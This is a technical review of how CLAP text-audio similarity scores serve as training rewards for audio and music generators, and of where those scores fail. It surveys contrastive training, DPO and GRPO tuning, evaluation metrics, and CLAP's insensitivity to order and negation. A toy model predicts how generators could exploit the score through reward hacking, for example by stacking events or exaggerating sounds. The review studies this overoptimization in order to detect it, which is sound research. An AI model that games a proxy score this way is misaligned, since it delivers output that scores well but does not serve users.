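# Exploitation of CLAP Similarity Rewards in Text-to-Audio and Music Generators

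## What is a CLAP score, and how does it come to train an audio generator?

Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining (CLAP) trains two neural networks together, one for text and one for sound, so that they map a recording and a sentence describing it to nearby vectors in a shared space. The CLAP score measures how close the two vectors are, which gives an automatic estimate of how well a sound matches a text. Researchers use the score to evaluate text-to-audio generators, which produce sound effects, scenes or music from a written prompt, and since 2024 they have also used it to train these generators.

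Training on the CLAP score carries a risk common to all automatic rewards. The generator learns to do whatever raises the score, but the score captures only part of what a listener would judge. If the prompt asks for a dog barking and then a car passing, a clip might score well even if both sounds play at once for ten seconds, or if the bark is exaggerated and unrealistic. Whether generators actually develop these faults has to be tested, and interpreting the results requires knowing how the score works, where it enters training, and which measurements could detect the faults.

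### How CLAP learns to match sound and text

*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Microsoft, following CLIP, OpenAI's earlier model for images and text. An audio encoder turns a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies sound at which moment) into a vector. A text encoder does the same for a caption, and a small projection layer on each side gives the two vectors the same number of dimensions. The model trains on batches of N clips with their captions. Each batch contains N matching pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs require no extra data collection, because the method treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given clip.

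Most of the generators trained on CLAP use a later, public version, LAION-CLAP, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, trained with the following loss. Here a is an audio vector, t a text vector and τ a learned scaling factor (the paper prints the formula without its minus sign):

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(a_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot a_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(t_i\cdot a_j/\tau)}\right)$$

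The first term is small when a clip is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption is closer to its own clip than to the other clips. For example, if τ is 0.1 and a barking clip has a similarity of 0.5 with its own caption and of 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, the right caption gets a probability of 0.94 and the first term is only 0.07. Such a low loss does little to make the model encode anything more about the clip. If the other two captions describe rain and a piano, the word "dog" is enough to identify the right caption, and whether the dog barks once or six times makes no difference to the loss.

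Wu and colleagues collected 633,526 pairs of audio and text, but most of their largest training set, about 2.5 million clips, comes from AudioSet, whose 1.9 million clips have only labels. They turned the labels into captions, either with a template ("The sound of label-1, label-2, ..., and label-n") or with a language model that wrote sentences around the keywords. The labels contain no information about the order or repetition of sounds.

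After training, the score for any clip and prompt is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{CLAP score}(a,t)=\frac{f_a(a)\cdot f_t(t)}{\|f_a(a)\|\,\|f_t(t)\|}$$

A CLAP score can range from −1 to 1, but published generators score within a narrow part of that range. On AudioCaps, a standard set of short clips with human-written captions, four well-known systems score between 0.29 and 0.48, so the differences reported in papers are often only hundredths. CLAP is good at identifying which sounds are present. Without further training, Elizalde and colleagues' model correctly classified 82.6% of the clips in a set of environmental sounds, compared with 81% for people. But it counted the speakers correctly in only 17.9% of recordings that had between zero and ten speakers.

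### From a prompt to a sound

A generator of the kind that CLAP now trains works on compressed audio. An autoencoder first learns to squeeze a recording into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and to expand it again. The generator then learns from latents of real clips that its developers have mixed with random noise: it receives the mixture and the caption and has to undo the mixing. Diffusion models predict the noise. Tango, the base of the model that Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, tuned with CLAP, belongs to this kind. Flow-matching models, such as the one that Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TangoFlux*, built, predict a direction of travel instead. With x for the clean latent, ε for the noise, c for the prompt and t for the share of noise in the mixture,

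$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-x,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{FM}=\mathbb{E}\,\|u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v\|^2 .$$

To produce a new clip, the generator starts from pure noise and moves in small steps against the predicted direction until t reaches zero. The decoder then turns the resulting latent into sound. TangoFlux takes 50 steps and Tango 2 takes 200. Some music generators, such as MusicGen, instead predict discrete audio tokens one at a time.

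In this training, the generator learns to imitate captioned recordings, but its finished clips are never compared with their prompts. Hung and colleagues note that such models sometimes leave out an event the prompt names or add one it doesn't mention. Preference tuning is meant to correct this.

### Why a similarity score became a reward

Text-to-audio output can't be checked the way a language model's arithmetic or code can, because countless different recordings would be right for a prompt like "rain on a tin roof". Hung and colleagues say the central difficulty is that text-to-audio has no verifiable rewards, no gold-standard answers and no off-the-shelf reward models like those available for language models. People could judge the clips, as they did for BATON, a 2024 alignment framework, but Hung and colleagues call such labelling impractical at scale. In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and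 Lee (2026) make a similar complaint about the cost of listener-rated benchmarks.

CLAP was initially attractive as a reward because it was free, fast and already familiar from AudioLDM, a generator that used CLAP vectors to steer its output. Hung and colleagues (2024) wrote that they "assume" CLAP can serve as a reasonable proxy. They supported this with a test that used CLAP to pick the best of several clips and a CLAP score as one of three measures of success. They also dismissed audio language models (language models that accept sound as input) as too noisy to supply preferences. By 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues were training a generator on such a model's answers in *Resonate*, though they observed that existing methods still relied predominantly on CLAP. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) report that some form of preference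 tuning has become an increasingly common last stage of training for music generators.

### Where the score acts

The least invasive use of a CLAP score is best-of-N selection, which does not change the generator. The generator produces N clips for a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest CLAP score. The selected clip is always one the generator would have made anyway, which limits how far it can differ from the generator's usual output.

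CLAP can also be used to build training data. The generator makes several clips per prompt, CLAP ranks them, and the top and bottom clips become the winner and loser of a preference pair. Tango 2 and TangoFlux both work this way, with different rules for choosing the pairs. A third method uses human labels. Annotators mark clips as good or bad, and a separate reward model learns to predict their marks. If that model takes CLAP vectors as input, it learns from human judgments but still can't use any information that CLAP's encoders discarded. Finally, the score can serve as an online reward, computed on new clips during training, so that the generator keeps adjusting to it.

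Preference pairs and online rewards both aim at the same trade-off, which Majumder and colleagues set out in its general form:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(c,x)\,]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward r of the clips x that the tuned generator π_θ produces for prompts c. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the tuned generator moves away from the original, π_ref. When β is small, the reward dominates the penalty.

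**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** reaches for this goal without computing a reward during training. It needs only the pairs. For a flow-matching generator, write ℓ(x) for the error that a model makes when it predicts the direction v for clip x, with w for the winner and l for the loser, and σ for the logistic function. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^w)-\ell_{ref}(x^w))-(\ell_\theta(x^l)-\ell_{ref}(x^l))\big]\Big).$$

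Training compares the tuned generator with a frozen copy of the original on both clips. The loss depends only on how much more the tuned generator has gained on the winner than on the loser, so it can fall even when the errors on both clips rise, as long as the loser's rises faster. Hung and colleagues observed this in TangoFlux. DPO also ignores the size of the CLAP difference. It treats a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 the same as one whose scores differ by 0.2, unless the developers first discard pairs with close scores.

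**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** keeps the reward in the loop. As Li and colleagues adapted it to flow matching, one round goes as follows:

1. The current generator produces a group of G clips for one prompt (24 in their main setting). The usual sampler follows a fixed path from each starting noise, so they add randomness along the way to make it explore.
2. The reward model scores each finished clip.
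3. Each score becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread: $\hat{A}^i=(R^i-\text{mean}(R))/\text{std}(R)$.
4. An update makes the steps that led to clips above the average more probable and the other steps less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large jumps, and a KL penalty holds the generator near its starting point.

Because of the division in the third step, a difference between clips that is too small for any listener to notice can push the generator as hard as a large one. For example, four clips with CLAP scores of 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50 receive advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four clips whose scores lie ten times closer together receive the same advantages.

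### Reward overoptimization

A reward such as the CLAP score is a proxy for a quality that is impractical to measure at every step. Reward overoptimization means raising the proxy past the point where that quality stops improving or begins to fall. Li and colleagues call much the same danger reward hacking. The KL penalty is one way to limit it. Hung and colleagues add another, the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winning clip, because they expect DPO alone to pull the output away from realistic audio.

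The score rises both when training succeeds and when it overoptimizes, so telling the two apart requires a second measurement that played no part in training. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a small demonstration using three automatic metrics and one music generator. Each time they built preference pairs from a single metric, that metric went up and at least one of the others went down. This shows that the proxies conflict, but not which of them listeners would agree with, so Wang and colleagues also ran a listening test on their best model.

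### The instruments for measuring the result

| Measure | Computed from | Uses the prompt? | Uses real audio? | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (FD, FAD) | feature statistics of whole sets of clips | no | yes, a reference set | lower |
| Label divergence | class probabilities from an audio tagger | no | yes, the prompt's reference clip | lower |
| Inception score | class probabilities across a set | no | no | higher |
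| Audiobox scores | predicted human ratings, 1 to 10 | no | no | higher, except for complexity |
| CLAP score | cosine of text and audio vectors | yes | no | higher |
| AQAScore | probability that a model answers "yes" | yes | no | higher |
| Listener ratings (OVL, REL) | people's judgements | for REL | no | higher |

**Fréchet distance.** Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, proposed the audio version at Google. A pretrained network turns every clip into features, and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ summarises each set, r for real and g for generated:

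$$FD=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

In tests on distorted music, Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) had a correlation of 0.52 with listeners' choices, compared with 0.39 for the older signal-to-distortion ratio. The metric's name varies with the network used to extract audio features. *AudioGAR* (2026) follows a common convention, using FAD for features from VGGish and FD for features from PANNs, both sound classifiers. *TangoFlux* reports FD with features from a third network, OpenL3.

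Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) values from different feature extractors do not share a scale. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, put the same distorted recordings through six extractors. The largest distances exceeded 148 with one extractor but barely reached 1.0 with CLAP. Each extractor was also insensitive to some kind of distortion. Features from Whisper, a speech recogniser, hardly registered noise, while VGGish reacted strongly to slight pitch changes that listeners accept. On a scale from 0 to 1 for sensitivity to reversed or shuffled audio, VGGish reached 0.14 and Whisper 0.50, so an FAD on VGGish features could easily miss events in the wrong order. Jeong used artificial distortions and no listeners, so the link to real generator faults has yet to be shown.

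AudioCaps, the reference set, consists of recordings made in the wild, often of low fidelity, as Li and colleagues point out. When they fine-tuned their generator on it in the ordinary way, its predicted production quality fell. A generator whose output becomes cleaner than the references can move away from them, so its Fréchet distance can get worse even as listeners rate it higher.

**Label divergence** is the KL divergence between the sound-class probabilities that a tagger assigns to a generated clip and those it assigns to the reference clip for the same prompt. It can detect a missing bark or an unwanted siren. Because the tagger gives one set of probabilities for the whole clip, the metric captures little about the order or number of sounds. It also penalises a clip that fits the prompt but differs from the reference.

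**The inception score** is high when the tagger is confident about each clip and the classes vary across clips. It equals $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)))$, where x is a clip and y is its class. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a clear and varied set of wrong sounds can score well. Exaggerated sounds might even score higher if they are easier to classify.

**Audiobox scores** come from *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained predictors on ratings of about 97,000 clips. Production quality (PQ) covers clarity, fidelity and other technical matters, and production complexity (PC) reflects the number of components in the audio. Content enjoyment (CE) is the listener's subjective pleasure, and content usefulness (CU) is the clip's value as raw material for creators. In a study of piled-up sounds, a higher PC score may mean a richer scene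 or a crowded one. The predictors are limited here because they reduce all input to a single channel at 16 kHz, which removes stereo and everything above 8 kHz, and because their training data contained no synthetic audio. On a set of mostly machine-made sound effects, PQ correlated with listeners' overall quality ratings at only 0.355 and PC at 0.092.

**AQAScore** replaces the comparison of vectors with a question. Kuan and colleagues give an audio language model the clip and ask whether it contains the sound events the text describes. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

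$$AQAScore=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

It matched listeners' judgments better than CLAP did with most of the models tested. But the question is only whether the events are present, so a clip that plays all of them at once and far too loudly could still correctly get a "yes".

**Listener ratings** come closest to measuring the quality that all the other metrics are meant to estimate. Papers usually collect two ratings, overall audio quality (OVL) and relevance to the prompt (REL), from small studies. Hung and colleagues had at least four annotators rate each clip for 50 prompts, and Li and colleagues had ten experts rate a sample of ten clips. Neither scale separately measures whether sounds overlap when they shouldn't or whether a bark is exaggerated, so a listener who noticed such a fault could only reflect it in a general score.

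### Why a CLAP score cannot check a CLAP-trained model

If the same CLAP model provides both the training reward and the evaluation score, a higher score shows that the optimization worked. The score could have risen because the clips improved or because training led the generator to exploit a weakness in the score.

Evaluating with a different checkpoint (saved set of weights) from the one used in training gives only limited protection against exploitation. Hung and colleagues ranked their training clips with one LAION-CLAP checkpoint and evaluated with another, the "fusion" variant. According to Wu and colleagues, the plain and fusion models use the same training data and loss but handle long recordings differently. The fusion model combines a compressed version of the whole recording with three ten-second excerpts. Hung and colleagues evaluated only the first ten seconds of each clip,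 so this difference did not apply. Because the weights differ, the second checkpoint can still catch a generator that exploits a quirk of the first, but both checkpoints will share any weakness that comes from the captions or the loss.

A CLAP from another laboratory is a better choice, and Li and colleagues report scores from Microsoft's. However, the first Microsoft model and LAION's were both trained on AudioCaps and Clotho, another captioned collection, and the later Microsoft version described in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations* (2023) keeps the symmetric contrastive loss. Evidence from music suggests that the shared training approach matters more than the particular weights. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) altered the meaning of captions and tested four contrastive music-text models on them. None could reliably tell the original captions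 from the altered ones.

Other metrics can also depend on CLAP. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) and *Exploring Representation Autoencoders for Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) both compute their Fréchet distance on LAION-CLAP features and report it next to a CLAP score. For a generator trained on LAION-CLAP, those two metrics would not be independent checks. The same concern applies to AQAScore when it is used as a reward. Li and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-Omni and evaluated with Qwen3-Omni to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but Qwen3-Omni is a newer model of the same family. Their listening test, though small, is a stronger safeguard.

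## What does a CLAP score miss, and what could a generator gain from it?

Training on CLAP scores can't steer a generator towards the better of two clips if they score the same, and it steers the generator towards the worse clip if that one scores higher. The faults to expect are therefore those that leave the score unchanged or raise it. Researchers have looked for such faults by changing captions and recordings in controlled ways, and by comparing CLAP scores with listeners' ratings.

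### Order, attributes and negation

A contrastive model can do well at audio search while using very little of a caption. In *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language*, Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023) trained such a model twice on 123,000 captioned clips, first with the full captions and then with only their nouns and verbs. One caption became "Vehicle passing forest road birds chirp background". They then searched for clips using full captions and counted how often the right clip was in the first ten results. On AudioCaps, the two versions succeeded 79.8% and 79.6% of the time. On Clotho, the version trained on nouns and verbs did slightly better, with 52.4% against 50.5%.

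This could just mean that the search was too easy, so Wu, Nieto and colleagues also changed the meaning of the queries. They replaced "then" with "as" in 1,205 captions, which turns consecutive sounds into simultaneous ones, and success fell only from 86.3% to 84.4%. In another test, they replaced "before" with "after", or the reverse, in 176 captions. The true caption was closer to the recording than the false one about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

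Wu, Nieto and colleagues traced part of the fault to the model's design. Such systems pool their audio features over the whole clip, usually by averaging, before comparing it with a text, and an average is the same whichever sound came first. When they replaced these last layers with a small Transformer that keeps track of position, the result on "before" and "after" rose to 55%. Adding 50,000 synthetic examples of the two words raised it to 68%, while the original design stayed at 51% with the same additional data. However, the new design was worse at ordinary search, finding 73.0% of AudioCaps clips compared with 79.0%, so a developer choosing by search results would pick the design that can't tell "before" from "after".

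*CompA* (Ghosh, Seth et al., 2023) tested several published models, including LAION-CLAP, on recordings that differ only in how their sounds are combined. Each test item has two recordings with the same sounds and two captions with the same words. In the 400 items on order, a dog might bark before an engine starts in one recording and after it in the other. A quarter of these items add a third recording, in which the sounds coincide. The 200 items on attributes change which sound a description belongs to, for example whether the baby laughs and the woman cries or the other way round. The text score is the share of items in which a model matches every recording to its caption, the audio score is the share in which it matches every caption to its recording, and the group score is the share in which it does both.

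| Percentage of items correct | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.60 | 91.20 | 87.40 | 80.30 | 82.40 | 79.80 |
| Guessing | 19.70 | 19.70 | 16.67 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| LAION-CLAP | 24.00 | 9.25 | 5.50 | 34.78 | 6.52 | 5.07 |
| CompA-CLAP (a repaired model) | 40.70 | 35.60 | 33.85 | 44.28 | 22.52 | 15.13 |
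| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, asked yes or no | 67.00 | 52.00 | 45.75 | 44.16 | 37.06 | 24.87 |

The last row comes from Kuan and colleagues, who ran AQAScore on the same items. They also tested five LAION-CLAP checkpoints, whose group scores on order were between 1.75% and 4.50%.

LAION-CLAP's audio scores are well below chance, which is more worrying for a reward than chance-level scores would be. A model gets such a result when one recording scores higher than the other for both captions. In an invented example, recording A has the dog first and scores 0.45 with "dog, then engine" and 0.44 with "engine, then dog". Recording B has the engine first and scores 0.38 and 0.39. Each recording is slightly closer to its own caption, so the text score counts the item as correct. But A scores higher than B for both captions, so if a user asked for the engine first, a generator trained on these scores would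 still get a higher reward for clips like A. This is the pattern to expect when reordering a caption hardly moves its vector and the recordings differ in other ways that affect the score.

CLAP models also handle negation poorly. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) gave models a clip and four descriptions, and counted the description with the highest similarity as the model's answer. The LAION-CLAP checkpoints were correct on 74% to 85% of AudioCaps items when the right description stated which sounds were present, but on about 1% or fewer when it stated that some sound was absent. Guessing would give 25%. The wrong options included descriptions that deny a sound the clip contains, and naming the sound is apparently enough to raise the similarity, even in a denial.

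Kuan and Lee then built 1,000 pairs of mixtures in which they controlled every sound. The clips in each pair shared two sounds. One clip also contained a third sound, Y, and the other had a similar filler sound in its place. For the query "with Y", the clip containing Y scored 0.072 higher on average. For "with no Y", it should have scored lower, but it still scored 0.018 higher. A generator asked for rain without thunder might therefore earn a slightly higher reward for including the thunder. Kuan and Lee also found that a query's vector stayed close to the vector for a plain list of the same sounds. Li and colleagues give this kind of bag-of-words behaviour as a reason not to rely on CLAP as a reward. CLIP shows a similar weakness with images.

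The score changes little when the order of events changes, but it can change when a user rewords a request. *CORA* (Woo, Kong and colleagues, 2026) rewrote captions as commands, questions, indirect requests, key phrases and statements, then checked where the right clip ranked among more than 3,000 others. With LAION-CLAP, the right clip fell by an average of 50 places for AudioCaps captions and 215 for captions from the MACS dataset. With Microsoft's CLAP, it rose by 110 places on AudioCaps. The distance the text vector moved hardly predicted the change in rank (a correlation of 0.084). Apparently, even a small movement can reorder clips with similar scores, and clips made for the same prompt often have similar scores.

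### Attempts to repair the fault

The most direct fix is to train on false captions that name the right sounds, which ordinary training batches rarely contain. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 write captions with swapped events or attributes and trained their CompA-CLAP to reject them. They then continued training on about 251,000 synthetic clips made by joining or overlaying single sounds. The group score on order rose to 33.85%, though part of the gain came from a stronger starting model, which already reached 11.50%. On attributes, CompA-CLAP remained slightly below chance. It also did worse with prepositions it had not been trained on.

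Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-CLAP*, added a loss that compares each clip directly with its true caption t and a reordered version t̂:

$$L_t=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot t_i)}{\exp(a_i\cdot t_i)+\exp(a_i\cdot \hat t_i)}$$

Captions t and t̂ name the same sounds, so the loss can fall only if the vectors also reflect order. In a test with reordered captions, T-CLAP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for LAION-CLAP and 45.7% for Microsoft's model. When the researchers reordered the audio instead, T-CLAP reached 72.0% and LAION-CLAP 53.2%. The false captions in the test were made in much the same way as those in training, so the gain on freely written prompts may be smaller. Some of the gain did carry over to generation. When Yuan and colleagues trained AudioLDM with each model as its text encoder, listeners' average rating for correct timing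 rose from 2.8 with LAION-CLAP to 3.8 with T-CLAP. In that experiment, T-CLAP supplied the generator's input and was not used as a reward.

A single vector may not be enough to describe a whole clip. *CoSTALA* (2026) treats it as a bottleneck and aligns text with individual sound events as well as with the full sequence. *SCLAP* (2026) also aligns the structure of sounds over time. It is most clearly better than ordinary CLAP at locating sounds within long recordings, and is only competitive with it on short ones. There may also be a theoretical limit. Woo and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kang and colleagues that no embedding space of CLIP's type can get both attribute binding and composition right. CLAP has the same basic design, so repairs that keep one vector for the audio and one for the text may continue to improve one ability while weakening another.

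### How well the score agrees with listeners

The weakness in composition matters more because CLAP scores agree only moderately with listeners' judgments. On PAM, a dataset in which people rated the match between text and audio from 1 to 5, scores from the best LAION-CLAP checkpoint have a linear correlation of 0.472 with the ratings and a rank correlation of 0.477. Kuan and colleagues obtained 0.518 and 0.589 with AQAScore on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and Li and colleagues later measured 0.575 and 0.586 with Qwen3-Omni. A straight-line prediction from the CLAP score accounts for about 22% of the variation in ratings. For Qwen2.5-Omni the figure is about 27%, so changing the reward model still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

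*RELATE* (Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of ratings. Listeners scored from 0 to 10 how well a text matched real AudioCaps recordings and clips from four generators: AudioLDM, AudioLDM 2, Tango and Tango 2. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) found that the rank correlation between CLAP scores and these ratings was only 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for Microsoft's CLAP. On the same dataset, Kuan and colleagues report 0.432 for their best LAION-CLAP checkpoint and 0.351 for their worst. *Human-CLAP* excluded listeners who gave high ratings to deliberately mismatched clips, and it set negative CLAP scores to zero. These choices and the difference in checkpoints may explain some of the gap. No single one of these numbers is a safe estimate of how well CLAP agrees with people.

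For preference training, a more useful figure is how often CLAP picks the clip that people prefer. Kuan and colleagues paired clips that BATON's annotators had marked as good with clips marked as bad for the same prompt. The best LAION-CLAP checkpoint picked the good clip in 69.0% of pairs for prompts with two sounds and 61.9% for prompts with three. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 71.0% and 67.8%. If developers labelled these pairs with CLAP, nearly a third of the two-sound pairs and more than a third of the three-sound pairs would train the generator towards the bad clip. The error rate in Tango 2 or TangoFlux could be lower, because both take their pairs from the extremes of a larger group of clips. But the results suggest that the labels become less reliable as prompts become more complex, and complex prompts are where generators need the most help.

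Takano and colleagues tried to close the gap by tuning LAION-CLAP on human ratings. Their best version of this model, Human-CLAP, minimises

$$L=0.1\,L_{wSCE}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i-y_i|,$$

where h is the listeners' rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and y is the CLAP score with negative values set to zero. If listeners gave a clip 3 out of 10 and CLAP gives it 0.6, the second term pulls the score down towards 0.3. The first term, L_wSCE, is CLAP's usual contrastive loss with each pair's contribution multiplied by h, so a pair that listeners considered a complete mismatch no longer counts as a match. Ordinary CLAP training treats every caption as equally right for its clip.

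Training on only 1,925 rated pairs raised the rank correlation on the test set from 0.280 to 0.457. Most of the gain came from fitting the ratings directly, which reached 0.453 on its own. However, the model that Takano and colleagues trained this way gave overly high scores to clips that listeners had rated close to zero, and such errors would be harmful in a reward.

| Source of the clips | LAION-CLAP | Human-CLAP |
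|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.201 | 0.358 |
| AudioLDM | 0.288 | 0.589 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.332 | 0.538 |
| Tango | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| Tango 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |

These rank correlations are lowest for Tango 2, the only generator of the four that its developers tuned with CLAP. But they are nearly as low for Tango, which had no such tuning, and for the real recordings. Correlations also tend to shrink when the clips in a group are similar in quality, so we can't tell from the table whether Tango 2's are low because it exploits the score.

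Human-CLAP is one of several such attempts. Kanamori and colleagues trained their own predictor of the ratings, and *SPO-CLAPScore* (2026) tuned a CLAP-based scorer for XACLE, a challenge to build metrics that agree with people. The agreement with listeners in this work applies to clips from existing generators. A generator trained with Human-CLAP as its reward could start producing clips unlike any that the listeners rated, and the tuned score may be no more reliable than the original on those clips. Human-CLAP also still reduces each clip to one vector.

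### What the score would reward in a toy example

The tests above show what barely affects the score. To see what a generator could gain, it helps to work through a toy example with invented vectors. Let d stand for a dog, r for rain and b for background sound. Each is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other two. The caption "a dog barks and rain falls" has the vector (d + r)/√2. A clip's vector is the sum of its sounds, each weighted by how much of the clip it takes up through loudness or duration. The score is then

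$$s=\frac{w_d+w_r}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{w_d^2+w_r^2+w_b^2}}.$$

For the clip d + r + 0.5b, the length of the vector is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5, so the score is 2/(1.5 × √2), or 0.94.

| Caption | Clip | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| dog and rain | d + r, at once or one after the other | 1.00 |
| dog and rain | d + r + 0.5b | 0.94 |
| dog and rain | d + r + an unrequested sound at full weight | 0.82 |
| dog and rain | d alone | 0.71 |
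| dog | 0.5d + 0.5b | 0.71 |
| dog | 0.1d + 0.9b | 0.11 |

Overlap doesn't lower the score, because the toy model adds sounds together regardless of their order. With background sound present, overlap can even raise the score. Suppose a ten-second clip has a steady background half as loud as the named sounds. If the dog barks for the first five seconds and rain falls for the last five, the clip is 0.5d + 0.5r + 0.5b and scores 0.82. If both sounds play for all ten seconds, it is d + r + 0.5b and scores 0.94. If they overlap for five seconds and then stop, the score is 0.82 again. The score rises only when the sounds fill more of the clip, and they can't both fill all of it without overlapping. The toy model therefore predicts event stacking, in which the generator plays the requested sounds simultaneously or continuously even though the prompt implies an order, pauses or single occurrences.

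Repeating a sound or making it more prominent also raises the score. A single bark in a quiet street might be 0.1d + 0.9b, which scores 0.11 for the caption "dog". Barking through half the clip, or making the bark much louder than the street, could bring the mixture to 0.5d + 0.5b and the score to 0.71. Moving to 0.9d + 0.1b raises the score to 0.99. The gains shrink but continue as long as any background remains, and GRPO can magnify even small differences.

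A CLAP reward could also lead a generator to make background sounds too loud. If the prompt is "a dog barks over faint rain" and its vector is still (d + r)/√2, a faithful mix such as 0.9d + 0.1r scores 0.78, while equal amounts of both score 1, so the generator would gain by making the rain louder. This assumes that the word "faint" barely changes the caption's vector. The poor results on attributes in CompA make that plausible but don't establish it.

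Natural ambience lowers the toy score because prompts rarely mention it. Most recordings contain some room hum or wind noise, and removing it raises the dog-and-rain clip's score from 0.94 to 1. Listeners might like the cleaner clip or find it artificial.

Adding an unrequested sound lowers the score because it lengthens the clip's vector without bringing it closer to the text. The toy model therefore doesn't support the idea that CLAP rewards dense audio in general. But leaving out one of two requested sounds lowers the score further, to 0.71, than adding one unrequested sound, which lowers it to 0.82. When it is unclear whether a sound belongs, a generator may therefore score higher by including it. Sounds that the prompt explicitly excludes are a special case, since Kuan and Lee found that naming a sound, even after "no", can raise the score of clips that contain it.

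### Where real encoders may depart from the toy

Differences between real CLAP scores are much smaller than those in the toy example. In the toy example, when a caption names three sounds, a clip containing all three scores 1 and a clip with a filler in place of the third scores 0.67, a difference of 0.33. Kuan and Lee's controlled mixtures, which allow a rough comparison, showed a difference of 0.072 in LAION-CLAP. Both differences are in the same direction, but real vectors are not at right angles as they are in the toy example. Texts about quite different sounds already have similar vectors, and the vector for rain may be close to the one for general background noise. A toy score of 0.94 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular CLAP score.

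Overlapping sounds can lower a CLAP score if one masks another, as when loud rain keeps the encoder from detecting a dog's bark. The effect of repetition depends on how the encoder combines different moments of a clip. If it averages them, every additional bark counts, but if it keeps the maximum, one clear bark may score as well as twenty. LAION-CLAP's audio encoder is a Transformer, whose behaviour probably lies between these cases and may vary from sound to sound. It is also slightly sensitive to order, since its 56.2% on Yuan and colleagues' test is somewhat better than guessing.

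The prediction about ambience is the most likely to fail. Takano and colleagues point out that captions in CLAP's training data often leave out some of what a clip contains. A model trained to match a street recording to the caption "a dog barks" may learn to ignore the street noise. Or it may learn to associate barking with outdoor noise, in which case a clean bark would score lower than one with noise behind it.

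But a real encoder also offers ways to raise the score that the toy lacks. The toy has a single vector for "dog", while recordings of dogs vary, and some barks will lie closer to the caption than others. Training could favour the most typical or most easily recognised bark and reduce variety, even if loudness and repetition stayed the same. Features of the sound unrelated to dogs may also raise the score, and finding them would require inspecting the trained generator's output.

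The toy model makes no prediction about audio quality, because it has no vector for distortion. In real encoders, the link between the score and quality appears weak. In *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), keeping the clip with the highest CLAP score out of several raised the CLAP score by 10.8% but raised predicted production quality by only 1.4%. If so, a generator trained on the score would get little reward for preserving quality, except where distortion makes a named sound harder to recognise.

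## What happens when CLAP only chooses or steers the output, without training the generator?

With best-of-N selection, CLAP's blind spots can affect only which clips are kept. Other methods optimize the score more aggressively. Evolutionary search intervenes while a clip is still being generated, and some editing tools keep adjusting audio effects until the score stops rising.

### How far best-of-N can move the output

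For a given prompt, rank all the clips the generator could make by CLAP score, and let u be the share of them that score lower than a particular clip. For an ordinary clip, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N clips, high values are more likely, with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence of the selected output π_N from the original output π_ref is then

$$D_{KL}(\pi_N\|\pi_{ref})=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

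With N = 5 clips, this is 1.61 − 0.80, or about 0.81 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). It grows slowly with N, to 1.40 nats for ten clips and 3.62 for a hundred.

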